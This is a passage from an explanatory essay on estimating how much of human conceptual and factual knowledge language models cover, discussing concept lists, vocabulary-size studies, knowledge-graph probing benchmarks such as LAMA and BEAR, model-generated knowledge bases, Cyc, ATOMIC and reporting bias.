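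Other lists also give properties for each concept. In 2005 the psychologist Ken McRae and his colleagues published the properties that people gave for 541 living and non-living things, and CSLB later published a similar collection. Hebart and colleagues note that researchers chose the concepts for such collections mostly because earlier studies had used them. McRae's team also dropped any property that fewer than five of 30 people mentioned, and CSLB dropped those that only one person mentioned. Neither published list therefore includes the properties mentioned by only one person, which a statistician would need to estimate how many properties are missing.

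### What lists of words leave out

People have concepts that aren't in any dictionary. Anyone who has lost a spoon down the gap beside a fridge has a concept of that gap, but English has no noun for it. Hebart and colleagues acknowledge that a list based on nouns may favour areas where the language has many words, such as food, whether or not people's minds divide things up that way. They mention that researchers could avoid words by testing which randomly chosen objects people can tell apart, but they think this would be hard to do.

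Many perceptual distinctions have no noun either. A cook can hear when frying onions need a lower heat and smell when milk is about to turn. Concept lists also tend to leave out relations. WordNet covers nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs but not prepositions, so it has no entry for the "in" of "there is beer in the fridge". THINGS excludes "father" and "granddaughter" because they describe relationships.

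The largest omission may be concepts that people make up when they need them. *Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) gives the example of "things to take from one's home during a fire", which includes children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. These have little else in common, and most people have never thought of them as a group, but someone whose house is burning can form the category at once. Other examples include "things that could fall on your head" and "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia".

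These categories work much like familiar ones. A chair is a better example of furniture than a bookcase is, and Barsalou found that the members of made-up categories vary just as much in how good an example they are. The main difference was that made-up categories were much more weakly linked to their members in memory. He thought there were indefinitely many such categories and that listing them all would probably be impossible, so he drew conclusions only about the few he tested.

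Nobody needs to list "fewer than 101 beers" separately, because its words are already on the list. A defender of word lists could say the same of "things to take from one's home during a fire", but understanding "take", "home" and "fire" isn't enough to work out that the dog should be saved before the stereo. That also requires knowledge of what people care about, what they can carry and what they can replace. A model could have every word in the phrase and still choose badly, and checking it against a word list wouldn't reveal the problem.

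### How many words does an adult know?

Words are easier to count than concepts, but researchers disagreed widely even about how many words a person knows. In *How Many Words Do We Know?*, Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016) collected estimates for English-speaking adults, mostly students, that ranged from under 10,000 to over 200,000.

The highest estimate came from G. W. Hartmann in 1946. He took 50 words from an unabridged Webster's dictionary, one from the same position on every fortieth page, and asked 106 undergraduates what the words meant. The students could explain 26.9 of the 50 on average, or 53.8%. The dictionary had 400,000 words, so he estimated that the students knew 53.8% of them, or about 215,000.

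This is the same reasoning as the librarian's with the French books. Language Log's *Dictionary-sampling estimates of vocabulary knowledge* explains that it doesn't matter that a few words are very common and most are rare, because a random draw is equally likely to pick any word in the dictionary. But the draw has to be random, and picking the word at a fixed spot on a page favours words with long entries, which are often common. Nation (1993), in *Using dictionaries to estimate vocabulary size*, concluded that most published estimates were misleading because researchers hadn't followed the necessary sampling steps. Hartmann's sample of 50 words was also small, so chance alone could have moved the estimate by as much as 14 percentage points, or 55,000 words, in either direction. Testing more students on the same 50 words wouldn't have helped.

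The choice of list made an even bigger difference. Hartmann's 400,000 words included names, compounds and different forms of the same word. Goulden, Nation and Read (1990), in *How large can a receptive vocabulary be?*, tried to settle what to count as a word before testing anyone. They used a later edition of Webster's, which had 267,000 entries once they ignored inflections such as "displayed". Removing names and repeated entries for words with several meanings left 208,000. They then counted only base words, which aren't built from other words, so "effort" counts but "effortless" and "flowerpot" don't. That left 54,000. Twenty graduates marked which words they knew from a sample of 250, and the average estimate was 17,200 base words.

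Hartmann's estimate was 12.5 times as high, mostly because his list was 7.4 times as long. His students also knew a larger share of it, by a factor of 1.7.

Brysbaert and colleagues published a new list, which they made by combining word counts from collections such as film and television subtitles with lists used by spell checkers. They included a word if non-specialists were likely to be interested in knowing it, which gave them 61,800 words, not counting inflections or names. More than 221,000 people then took an online test in which they saw 67 of the words mixed with 33 invented ones and selected those they knew. Each person's score was the share of real words they selected minus the share of invented words they selected. Someone who selected 50 real words (75%) and one invented word (3%) would score 72%.

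They also grouped the 61,800 words into 18,269 families, each containing a base word and everything reasonably derived from it. This gave two estimates for a typical 20-year-old American from the same answers:

| What people had to do | What the list counted | Length of list | Share known | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the word (1946) | All dictionary entries | 400,000 | 54% | 215,000 |
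| Say whether they knew it (1990) | Base words | 54,000 | 32% | 17,200 |
| Explain it (a later test of the 1990 words) | Base words | 54,000 | 18% | 9,800 |
| Select it among invented words (2016) | Words without inflections | 61,800 | 68% | 42,000 |
| The same answers (2016) | Word families | 18,269 | 61% | 11,100 |

The share fell from 68% to 61% because well-known words tend to belong to large families. The "man" family has 325 members, including "repairman" and "congressman", while the "foramen" family has four. Someone who knew every word in the first family and none in the second would know 99% of the words but only half the families. This is the same problem as in the example of the ten kitchen items, but in real data.

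Neither way of counting is clearly right. Researchers disagree about whether "move" and "motion" belong to one family. Stoeckel, McLean and Nation (2020) warn that vocabulary tests overestimate what people know when they count a correct answer about one member of a family as knowledge of all the others. Blahuš, Jakubíček and colleagues (2025), who ran a similar experiment on Czech, treat choices like these as settings that anyone measuring a vocabulary has to choose.

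### Is one word one concept?

Even if everyone agreed on a count of words, it would match the number of concepts only if each word stood for one concept, and some words clearly stand for several. Brysbaert and colleagues estimate that about 5% of words have unrelated meanings, as "second" and "sack" do, and their test can't show which meanings a person knows. WordNet puts a word's different meanings in different synsets, but people don't always agree on which synset applies. When pairs of raters matched the nouns for THINGS to synsets, they agreed 83% of the time.

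People can also understand the same meaning of a word differently. To count the versions of a concept, Marti and colleagues asked 1,799 Americans about ten animals or ten politicians. Each person got one target, such as a finch, and saw every pair that could be made from the other nine, 36 in all. For each pair, they chose which one was more like the target. Every question came up twice, and people gave the same answer 88% of the time. The researchers used that figure to set how much random variation to expect among people who share a concept. A statistical model then sorted people into groups, adding a group only when it improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.

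With about 90 people per target, the model found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. Some versions were much more common than others, so the chance that two random people shared one ranged from about 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. People typically guessed that about two thirds of others would give the same answer as they did, even when hardly anyone did.

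Marti and colleagues also report that the average agreement between two people was 50%, and as low as 33% for some words. This can't be a simple rate of agreement, since two people answering by coin toss would agree on about half of the questions. The chance that two people share a version is easier to interpret.

In a second experiment with a different task, a thousand people answered yes or no to 105 questions about each of two animals or politicians, such as whether a finch is smart. The results were similar, with 6 to 11 versions of each animal concept and 6 to 16 of each politician. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided on whether seals are graceful.

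This is strong evidence that people differ, but weaker evidence that they have different concepts of a finch. A person's judgment of whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin depends on their concepts of all three animals. Two people could also know the same things about the animals and disagree about whether size or habitat matters more. People who disagree about whether seals are graceful may only disagree about what "graceful" means.

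If we required people to have the same version of a concept before saying they shared it, Cynthia's expected coverage of a stranger's ten animal concepts would be between 14% and 70%, even though both of them know all ten words. If we required only that they know the same word, it would be 100%. A language model's score would also depend on which requirement we chose.

Casasanto and Lupyan (2011), in *Ad hoc cognition*, suggest more radically that people may construct every concept afresh each time they use it, in which case there would be no stored concepts to list. Marti and colleagues reply that people fell into groups and repeated their answers reliably, so concepts can't be wholly different on every use. But people answered both times in the same session, so their reliability doesn't show that they would have the same concept of a finch a month later, or when thinking about finches for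 a different purpose.

### Does a list have to be complete?

Hebart and colleagues don't present THINGS as complete, and they published the words they excluded so that others could choose differently. Their approach suggests a reply to the complaint about missing concepts, which is that an incomplete list can still be useful if its compilers state how they chose the items. If a model recognised 95% of the objects in THINGS, we could say that it recognised 95% of a set of picturable objects that people name fairly consistently, without claiming anything about concepts outside that set.

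Different people may produce different lists from the same stated rule. The rule about what interests non-specialists included "aardwolf" and "zymurgy" but excluded "zymosis" and "aargh", and another team would probably have chosen differently. Publishing the full list largely solves this, because anyone can test a model on the same words.

It is harder to know whether a different but equally reasonable list would give the same result. Brysbaert and colleagues are fairly confident that doubling their list with specialist words would hardly change the number of words people know. If so, the share known would fall from 68% to about 34%, but the number known would stay at about 42,000. Coverage depends on that number, since words a person doesn't know aren't part of their world model. But Brysbaert and colleagues also mention a German study that started from 117,000 words and estimated that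 adults knew 73,000. German has more compounds written as single words, which explains some of the difference, but not why the German adults knew 33,000 words that don't divide into smaller parts, about three times the 11,100 English word families.

With a fixed list, we could calculate a proper coverage score for English vocabulary. In *Word prevalence norms for 62,000 English lemmas*, Brysbaert, Mandera and colleagues report how many people know each of 61,858 words. We could take all the words that at least 95% of people know, draw 500 at random and test a language model on them. We would know how many words there were in total and each word's chance of being selected. A recent model would probably score close to 100%, as it might on a test of whether it recognises the objects in THINGS.

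Going from there to a share of all human concepts requires knowing how much of the total the list contains. Call that fraction s, and suppose that a model has 95% of the concepts on the list. It might have none of the others or all of them, so its overall coverage is somewhere between

0.95 × s and 0.95 × s + (1 − s).

Coverage is between 47.5% and 97.5% if the list contains half of a person's concepts, and between 9.5% and 99.5% if it contains a tenth. Nobody knows s, the share of a person's concepts that the list contains, and it may have no definite value if people can make up new concepts without limit.

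Concepts are missing from these lists because they have no noun, can't be photographed or didn't exist until someone needed them. A model that learned mostly from text could easily do worse on some of those, such as the smell of milk that is about to go sour, than on the listed concepts. We therefore can't narrow the range by assuming that the missing concepts are like the listed ones, as we could assume for the unsampled books in a library.

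## Knowledge graphs and the limits of fixed relation types

Someone can know the words "Paris" and "France" without knowing that Paris is the capital of France. A knowledge graph records facts like this, which a word list leaves out. It is a database of triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). The object of one triple can be the subject of another, as in (France, shares border with, Spain), so the triples form a network. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wikidata, a public graph that volunteers edit, contains 1.62 billion statements about 113 million people, places and other things.

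A graph's schema is the fixed set of relation types it allows. We had no rule for counting beliefs, but with a schema we can count two triples as the same if all three parts match. This rule can still count one fact twice. For example, Wikidata has separate relations for "capital of" and "has capital", so it can store the same fact about Paris and France under each. But a graph is at least a finite list of separate items, and researchers have used such lists to test language models.

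### Turning a graph into a test

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose some relations, such as "capital of".
2. Write a sentence with two gaps for each relation, such as "[X] is the capital of [Y]."
3. Take a triple from the graph and put its subject in the first gap, which gives "Paris is the capital of ___."
4. Have the model fill in the blank.
5. Mark the answer correct if it matches the object in the graph.

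Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) used this procedure in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* to build LAMA, and most later tests were designed in response to it. They tested six models on facts from four sources. BERT-large, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in missing words, did best.

| Source | Relations | Facts | BERT-large correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE (births and deaths, from Wikipedia) | 3 | 5,527 | 10.5% |
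| T-REx (triples from Wikidata) | 41 | 34,039 | 32.3% |
| ConceptNet (everyday facts) | 16 | 11,458 | 19.2% |
| SQuAD (questions rewritten with blanks) | – | 305 | 17.4% |

These scores impressed people at the time because nobody had trained BERT to store facts. On the Wikidata triples, it did almost as well as a program that scored 33.8% by extracting facts from sentences known to state them. BERT got 74.5% on relations that pair each subject with a single object, such as capitals, but only 24.3% on relations where a subject can have many objects and an object can have many subjects.

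LAMA allowed only single-token answers. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, so "Paris" could be an answer but "Buenos Aires" could not. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) point out in *BEAR* that such a rule also excludes different answers for different models. Of 194 country names, BERT splits 32% into several tokens, while the related model RoBERTa splits 88%.

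Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence for each relation and noticed that other wordings sometimes did better. They argued that LAMA therefore gives a lower bound on what a model knows, since a model that fails with one sentence might succeed with another. They were right that a failure doesn't always show ignorance, but LAMA's scores aren't really a lower bound, because a model can also answer correctly without knowing the fact. A program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0% on the Wikidata triples. For the relation between places and continents, the most common answer was Antarctica, which was correct 72% of the time because the sample included so many small islands. Some subjects also give away the answer, as "Apple Watch" does if the question is which company makes it.

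### Ranking whole answers

Wiland and colleagues designed BEAR to avoid these problems. Instead of leaving a blank, they put each of several possible answers into the sentence and measured how probable the model found each complete sentence. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and multiplying these gives a probability for the whole sentence. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of that probability, so a score closer to zero means a more probable sentence. Their illustration uses the capital of Uganda:

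| Sentence | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| The capital of Uganda is Kampala. | −6.2 |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan. | −7.1 |
| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu. | −8.4 |
| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires. | −9.8 |

Kampala has the highest score, so the model's answer counts as correct. This method works for answers of any length, and for both models that predict the next word and models that fill in blanks. Within each relation, every answer is correct equally often, so always choosing the same one, such as Antarctica, wouldn't help. Wiland and colleagues also removed subjects whose names give away the answer.

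The BEAR benchmark has 7,731 facts covering 60 relations. Of the 22 models tested on it, Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters scored highest, at 66.9%. BERT-large scored 19.9%, and random guessing would score 4.7%. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

Wiland and colleagues started with 234 relations from Wikidata and removed two thirds of them by hand, then removed more for the final version. They dropped the relation for where a person lives because it changes too often, and the one for what an object is made of because Wikidata often lists only some of the materials. BEAR also has no relations with many correct answers on both sides. These decisions were sensible for a test with clear answers, but they favoured facts that are easy to mark over facts that people rely on. A cook, for example, needs to know what a pan is made of more than who directed a film. Wiland and colleagues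 acknowledge that BEAR doesn't test physical reasoning or the general properties of concepts.

BEAR uses three wordings for each relation because a model's accuracy can still depend on the wording. BERT's accuracy on capitals fell by about 80% when the sentence said that a country "has its governmental seat in" a city, but the Llama 2 models did equally well with both wordings.

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) used BEAR to study calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The researchers tested 21 models that predict the next word and eight that fill in blanks, and most were overconfident. Asking each question in five wordings and averaging the results gave the best estimates of confidence. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small Alibaba model that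 got 51% of the answers right, this reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from about 11 percentage points to 3. Giving models more wrong answers to choose from also improved calibration, especially for small models.

A scorer could use these results to give each item partial credit instead of a 1 or 0. That would hardly change a well-calibrated model's total, because its average confidence is close to the share of questions it gets right. Calibration helps us decide which answers to trust, but only for questions already on the list.

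### What doesn't fit in a triple

A model could get every BEAR question right and still lack much of what people know, because a triple has room for only three things. These are some examples from the kitchen:

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Nearest triple | What the triple omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions and degrees | Dropped glasses usually break, but a thick tumbler may survive a fall onto carpet | (glass, has property, fragile) | How often, and the tumbler |
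| Conditions | Milk boils over if the pan is full and nobody turns down the heat | (milk, can, boil over) | When it happens |
| Negation | There is no milk in the fridge | None | Everything |
| Events with many participants | Omar sold Lucia a fridge for €50 | (Omar, sold, fridge) | The buyer and the price |
| Procedures | Boil the water, then pour it over the tea | (tea, needs, boiling water) | The order |
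| Causes | This milk boiled over because the heat was too high | (high heat, causes, boiling over) | Whether this milk would have boiled over anyway |

Negation is awkward to represent because a missing triple is ambiguous. If (fridge, contains, milk) is absent, there may be no milk, or nobody may have entered what is in the fridge.

Database designers can work around most of these problems. They can record Omar's sale by giving it its own entry and linking the details to it: (sale 1, seller, Omar), (sale 1, buyer, Lucia), (sale 1, object, fridge) and (sale 1, price, €50). They need that entry because Omar might also sell a fridge to Cynthia for €80, and separate triples about Omar, fridges and prices wouldn't show who paid what. Wikidata similarly lets editors attach details such as dates to a statement, or record that something has no value for a relation. With enough such additions, a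 schema could probably express anything that people can write down.

But somebody has to think of each addition in advance, and the additions make counting harder. Omar's sale is one event but takes four triples, so it would count four times as much as "milk can boil over" in a score that weights all triples equally. LAMA and BEAR avoid this by using only simple triples, so they leave out conditions and exceptions even where a graph could hold them.

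### Correct answers that nobody recorded

Graphs also lack many facts that fit their schemas. Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, report that Wikidata recorded a native language for only about 260,000 people. They estimated that BERT could raise that number to 5.8 million, with 82% of its answers correct.

Tests such as LAMA cover only recorded facts, but a correct answer can still be marked wrong when a question has more than one. Wiland and colleagues give the example of "Germany shares a border with ___", where LAMA's listed answer is "Poland" and "Denmark" would be marked wrong. Petroni and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing the other correct answers in their data before ranking a model's choices, but this can't help with correct answers missing from the data.

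The choice of subjects also affects the scores. LAMA's Wikidata facts were all about subjects with a Wikipedia page. Veseli and colleagues drew a random sample of 3.9 million facts from Wikidata, using the same 41 relations but without requiring a page. They then measured what share of the facts BERT could supply if it gave only its most confident answers and at least 90% of those had to be right:

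| Relation | LAMA | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Native language | 68% | 61% |
| Manufacturer | 86% | 3% |
| Capital | 60% | 1% |

Part of the fall is technical, because BERT could give only single-token answers and nearly half of the answers in the random sample were longer. But the subjects in that sample were also far more obscure.

Unlike LAMA, the random sample lets us estimate what share of Wikidata's facts a model can supply for those 41 relations. This would be a share of a human world model only if Wikidata resembled one. But according to Ghosh and colleagues, 38% of Wikidata's entries are scholarly articles, and hardly anyone has heard of more than a tiny fraction of them.

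### Letting the model write the list

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, object to any test based on questions chosen in advance, because it can measure only the knowledge that researchers expected to find. They call this availability bias, a term psychologists use for relying on whatever comes easily to mind. Their alternative was to have OpenAI's GPT-4.1 supply the facts itself. They:

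1. started with one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush
2. asked the model for everything it knew about him, written as triples
3. had the model pick out the named people, places, works and so on among the objects
4. asked the same question about each of those, and continued for ten rounds
5. merged relations whose names meant nearly the same thing.

This took 18 days, cost $14,136 and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million subjects. The model could invent its own relations and used 936,000, which the researchers merged into 381,000. They checked a sample of 1,000 triples against the web and found that 75.5% were true, 5.0% were plausible and 19.5% were false.

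Ghosh and colleagues analysed the result and found that about 1.2 million of the subjects were people and 32% of the cities were in the United States. When they sorted a sample of 1,000 subjects by field, 84% came under the humanities or the arts and 0.2% under science. They also found the names of more than 30,000 image files for logos, and similar numbers for cover art and signatures. The file names support Hu and colleagues' complaint, since probably no one would think to test whether GPT-4.1 had memorised them.

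When the list recorded one person as the spouse of another, it included the reverse triple only 16% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues then asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing reverse facts, and it gave the right name in only 9% of cases. For most people, knowing that Ani is married to Omar and knowing that Omar is married to Ani are the same piece of knowledge, but they seem to have been two for GPT-4.1. A rule for deciding what counts as one piece of knowledge may therefore work for people but not for a model.

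But the method has its own availability bias. Hu and colleagues didn't choose the questions one by one, but they did choose what kind of thing to ask about. They follow up only named entities, such as people, cities and films, and their standard prompt requires the model to return an empty list for anything else. The model can therefore list facts about a company that makes fridges but never gets a question about fridges. The answers must also be triples, so conditions and procedures still don't fit, even though the relations are no longer fixed.

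### Different lists from the same model

Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested whether the method gives the same list each time. They ran a scaled-down version of the method ten times on each of three topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the German stock index DAX 40. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4.1.

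The Babylon lists were similar in length, averaging about 1,670 named entities, but many of the names differed. On average, 33% of the distinct names across two lists appeared on both. Two lists of 1,670 names would therefore share about 830, or half of each list. Some mismatches were only differences in wording, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk". Counting very similar names as matches raised the shared part to 58%.

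As Weller and colleagues did with lists of illnesses, we can use these overlaps to estimate how many names the model would produce if the researchers kept repeating the process. Each list contains about half of the names on another, so we estimate a total of about 3,400, or about 2,900 with the looser matching rule. Famous names come up in nearly every run and obscure ones hardly ever do, so the lists overlap more than random samples would, which probably biases both estimates downward.

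Some runs never finished. In Italian, German and French, GPT-4.1-mini was still producing names after four days, many of them slight variations on earlier ones, such as "government of Elam" and "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Meta's Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 entities connected with ancient Babylon by the time the researchers stopped it, including Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. Hu and colleagues also stopped their run while GPT-4.1 was still producing new output. The figure of 100 million triples therefore depends on when they stopped as well as on how much knowledge the model contained.

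*GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a tool, released in November 2026, that lets anyone build such a list in a web browser, for any topic and almost any model. Three earlier large lists cost about $3,500, $14,000 and $7,000, and researchers built each only once, in one language. The tool is also designed to detect when two names refer to the same thing. In a run about California that started from San Francisco, it merged five names for the BART rail system but kept Adobe the company separate from adobe the building material.

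The total depends on how readily the tool merges names. Lists about Babylon averaged 662 entities with the standard setting and 1,104 with a more cautious one. In a sample of the tool's merges into existing entries, 78% were correct, so neither total is obviously the right one. Language also matters. Google's Gemma 4 generated 63,900 facts about San Francisco in Spanish and 51,200 in English.

Giordano and colleagues argue against ordinary tests more sharply than Hu and colleagues did. They say a model might hold a million facts on subjects no test designer had considered, and no amount of testing would reveal them. They describe their own lists as a lower bound on what a model knows, since a different prompt might bring out more. This is a fair description as long as duplicates and things the model made up on the spot don't inflate the lists.

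### Dividing by a human total

Suppose somebody solved these problems and had a complete list of everything a model takes to be true. We could estimate how many items the model shares with Cynthia by drawing triples at random from the list and asking her about them. If the list had 100 million triples and she knew 1% of them, they would share a million. The model would then cover 50% of what Cynthia knows if she knows two million items, but only 1% if she knows 100 million. We can't work out her total from the model's list, because it leaves out the items that only she has, such as the four beers in her fridge.

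Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, came closer to a total. They prompted 20 models to list all the facts they could about each of 500 subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia, then compared the answers with facts extracted from each subject's Wikipedia article and from up to 20 web pages. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best; its answers included 34.9% of those facts.

This is a true fraction, but its denominator depends on how many pages the researchers collect. In a sample of subjects, they found that 20 pages contained 55% of the information in 50 pages and 41% of the information in 200. The numerator depends on what the model happens to mention. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 stated 17.2% of the facts with little reasoning and 30.6% with a lot, mainly because it answered more often. Restricting OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to a list of relations from Schema.org, a standard vocabulary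 for web pages, lowered its share to 11.7%, although what it did state was more accurate.

We could try to get a human total by using the same method on Cynthia, asking her for everything she knows about her sister, then about every person and place she mentions, and so on. If we started from her flatmate instead, she would probably produce a different list. If we asked only about things with names, neither list would include the fact that milk boils over.

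## Commonsense collections and what people leave unsaid

Few people would bother to write down that milk boils over. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down such everyday facts in a form that a computer could reason with. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives the examples that people don't eat while they are asleep, that a person's nose is normally visible but their heart isn't, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table.

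### Cyc's million rules

The unit in Cyc is an assertion in formal logic, which the program treats as true unless something overrides it. Lenat's team began with a simpler format, closer to triples, and found it awkward for statements such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio". They also attached each assertion to one or more contexts, so the assertion about noses can hold in daylight but not in total darkness. This let Cyc record many of the exceptions and conditions that a triple leaves out.

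In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules. By 1995 his staff had spent about a hundred person-years writing roughly a million rules by hand, using about 100,000 basic concepts. He had intended these rules to "prime the pump" by giving Cyc enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

That never happened on the scale he predicted. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Yuxi Liu puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and finds no evidence that Cyc ever became generally intelligent. Cyc did have some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged a possible case of insider dealing using an organisational chart, which showed that two people had once sat next to each other and so presumably knew each other.

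Lenat's figures are sometimes the closest available estimate of the size of common sense, but they estimate how much a program needs before it can learn by itself, not how much a person knows. Lenat also called the exact number of assertions a red herring. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, with rules such as "Surgeons are doctors", and one general rule that two occupations are more or less unconnected unless one is a kind of the other. Those thousand or so rules replace about a million others, such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". Although we can read everything stored in Cyc, which we can't do with a person's head, we still have to choose whether to count the thousand rules or the million they replace.

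### Volunteers and crowdworkers

Open Mind Common Sense, a later project, asked volunteers on the web for everyday facts in ordinary sentences. ConceptNet turned such sentences into triples, such as (go to zoo, causes, see animal), and added material from dictionaries and other databases, including a public portion of Cyc. ConceptNet grew to 3.4 million English triples with 36 types of relation, according to *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020). About 90% of these record things like synonyms and categories. Hwang and colleagues kept the 172,000 triples that described everyday human experience and passed their quality checks.

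ATOMIC, from 2019, contains about 880,000 if-then statements about events and how people react to them. Paid crowdworkers wrote all of them. The workers saw an event such as "X goes to the store" and filled in nine relations, including what X needed to do first, what X wanted and how others would be affected.

Hwang and colleagues then built a larger version, ATOMIC 2020, with 1.33 million statements and 23 relations. The number of statements varies enormously between relations:

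| Relation | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Object use | Bread: make French toast | 165,590 |
| Hindered by | X runs out of steam: drinks too much coffee | 106,658 |
| Has property | Bread: nice to eat | 5,617 |
| Causes | X runs out of steam: takes a break | 376 |

Hwang and colleagues collected 280 times as many hindrances as causes, but surely people don't know 280 times as many. They got a lot of hindrances because they asked workers what might prevent each event. Many causal expectations are also filed under other relations, such as an event's effects on X. The researchers also asked workers for creative uses of objects, and one answer was that a popcorn bucket can be worn as a hat, which some workers may have believed only after being asked.

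The collections also barely overlap. The original ATOMIC contained about 0.3% of the statements in a commonsense subset of ConceptNet. This mainly shows that their builders asked about different things, since ATOMIC is about social behaviour and ConceptNet is mostly about objects. If both were random samples from the same pool, the method we used for overlapping lists of illnesses would give a total of about 880,000 ÷ 0.003, or roughly 300 million statements, but I wouldn't rely on that number.

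### The obvious goes unsaid

Writing statements by hand is slow, so other researchers tried extracting them from text. They often assumed that the more frequently people write about something, the more common or typical it is. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, showed how badly this can fail, using counts from about a trillion words of web text:

| More frequent phrase | Count | Less frequent phrase | Count |
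|---|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | breathed | 725,034 |
| was late | 368,922 | was on time | 23,997 |
| won the race | 66,011 | lost the race | 10,430 |
| his, her, my or your eye(s) | 18,455,030 | his, her, my or your spleen | 47,216 |

People rarely mention that almost everyone has a spleen or that most races have more losers than winners. This tendency to mention the unusual and leave out the obvious is called reporting bias.

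Mentions of crashes can be compared with how often crashes happen. In the United States in 2006, there were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, counting any event that damaged the plane. The web text mentioned motorcycle crashes 269,158 times and plane crashes 603,933 times, which is fewer than three mentions for each motorcycle crash and about 7,300 for each plane crash. These ratios are rough because the text also covers other years and countries, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

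Gordon and Van Durme explain the bias partly with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People don't usually mention "the man with two legs", because the listener already assumes it. People also talk about what interests them. A scratch on someone's left arm may be rarer than a pregnancy, but it usually matters too little to report. So rarity alone doesn't predict what people write down, which makes the bias hard to correct with a formula.

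Hand-built collections can have a similar problem. Gordon and Van Durme quote Lenat's story that Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people in its collection from that time were famous.

### Do larger models overcome reporting bias?

People write about murder more often than breathing, so we might expect a language model trained on text to treat murder as more common. Early models did make mistakes like this. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) note that "green banana" appears more often than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books. When they asked RoBERTa, a 2019 model, what colour most bananas are, its top answer was green.

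They then tested larger models on 198 objects that have one typical colour, such as carrots. The colour that appears most often next to the object's name in books was right 43.9% of the time, and RoBERTa did about as well, at 42.9%. Given five worked examples, the largest GPT-3 model scored 82.3% and Google's PaLM scored 80.8%. Larger PaLM models gave answers closer to human judgements and slightly further from the book counts.

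This is good evidence that a model can learn an obvious fact that people rarely state, at least for colours. A model could learn such facts from ordinary text because, as Gordon and Van Durme point out, people reveal their expectations indirectly. Someone who writes "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break, and "both my legs hurt" implies that people usually have two. Liu and colleagues counted only colour words right next to an object, so the models may have learned from longer passages that say what most bananas look like.

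People who have to rely on what others say can have the same gaps. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research finding that blind people's beliefs about animal colours reflect the poor colour information in sighted people's language.

Scale has helped less with models that learn from captioned images. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) looked for four kinds of information that people tend to leave out of captions: where things are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happens before or after. It estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of billions of images from the web, gave usable information about spatial relations. Someone who sees a dog and a cat will write "a dog and a cat", and has no reason to add that the cat is on the left or that there are no parrots.

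The open models they tested scored 54 percentage points below people on average. Making one family of models larger and giving it more captions didn't produce these skills, and neither did adding captions translated from other languages. But for the same photographs, some captioning instructions produced two to three times as much counting and spatial description as others, and training on deliberately collected captions improved the models. Most of the models were a few years old, so the scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. The explanation should still apply to any caption collection, because more captions written for the same purpose will leave out the same things.

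Text-only models were also weak on spatial relations. When Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open models in 2024, the models did worst on these and best on social interactions, which people write about constantly. Reporting bias is a plausible reason, though spatial questions may also require more reasoning.

### How complete are the collections?

Builders of these collections wanted to know how much they had missed, but had no full list to check against. Hwang and colleagues compared collections with each other and found that ATOMIC 2020 contained 47.8% of the commonsense subset of ConceptNet. But they had copied statements from ConceptNet into ATOMIC 2020, so the figure partly measures how much they copied.

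A better method is to ask people for new statements and count how many are already in the collection. *Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents* (2021) tested Ascent++, a collection extracted from 365 million web pages, and several other collections this way, using the roughly 22,600 sentences in CSLB's property lists. For each sentence, a program found the most similar statement in the collection and counted a match if the similarity was above a threshold. Separately, raters judged whether statements sampled from each collection were at least sometimes true.

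| Collection | Statements | Judged true | Human sentences matched, loosely | Matched exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 0.5 million | 96% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| TupleKB (science facts) | 0.3 million | 92% | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| Ascent++ | 2.0 million | 88% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| Quasimodo (web searches and forums) | 6.3 million | 68% | 21.9% | 10.9% |
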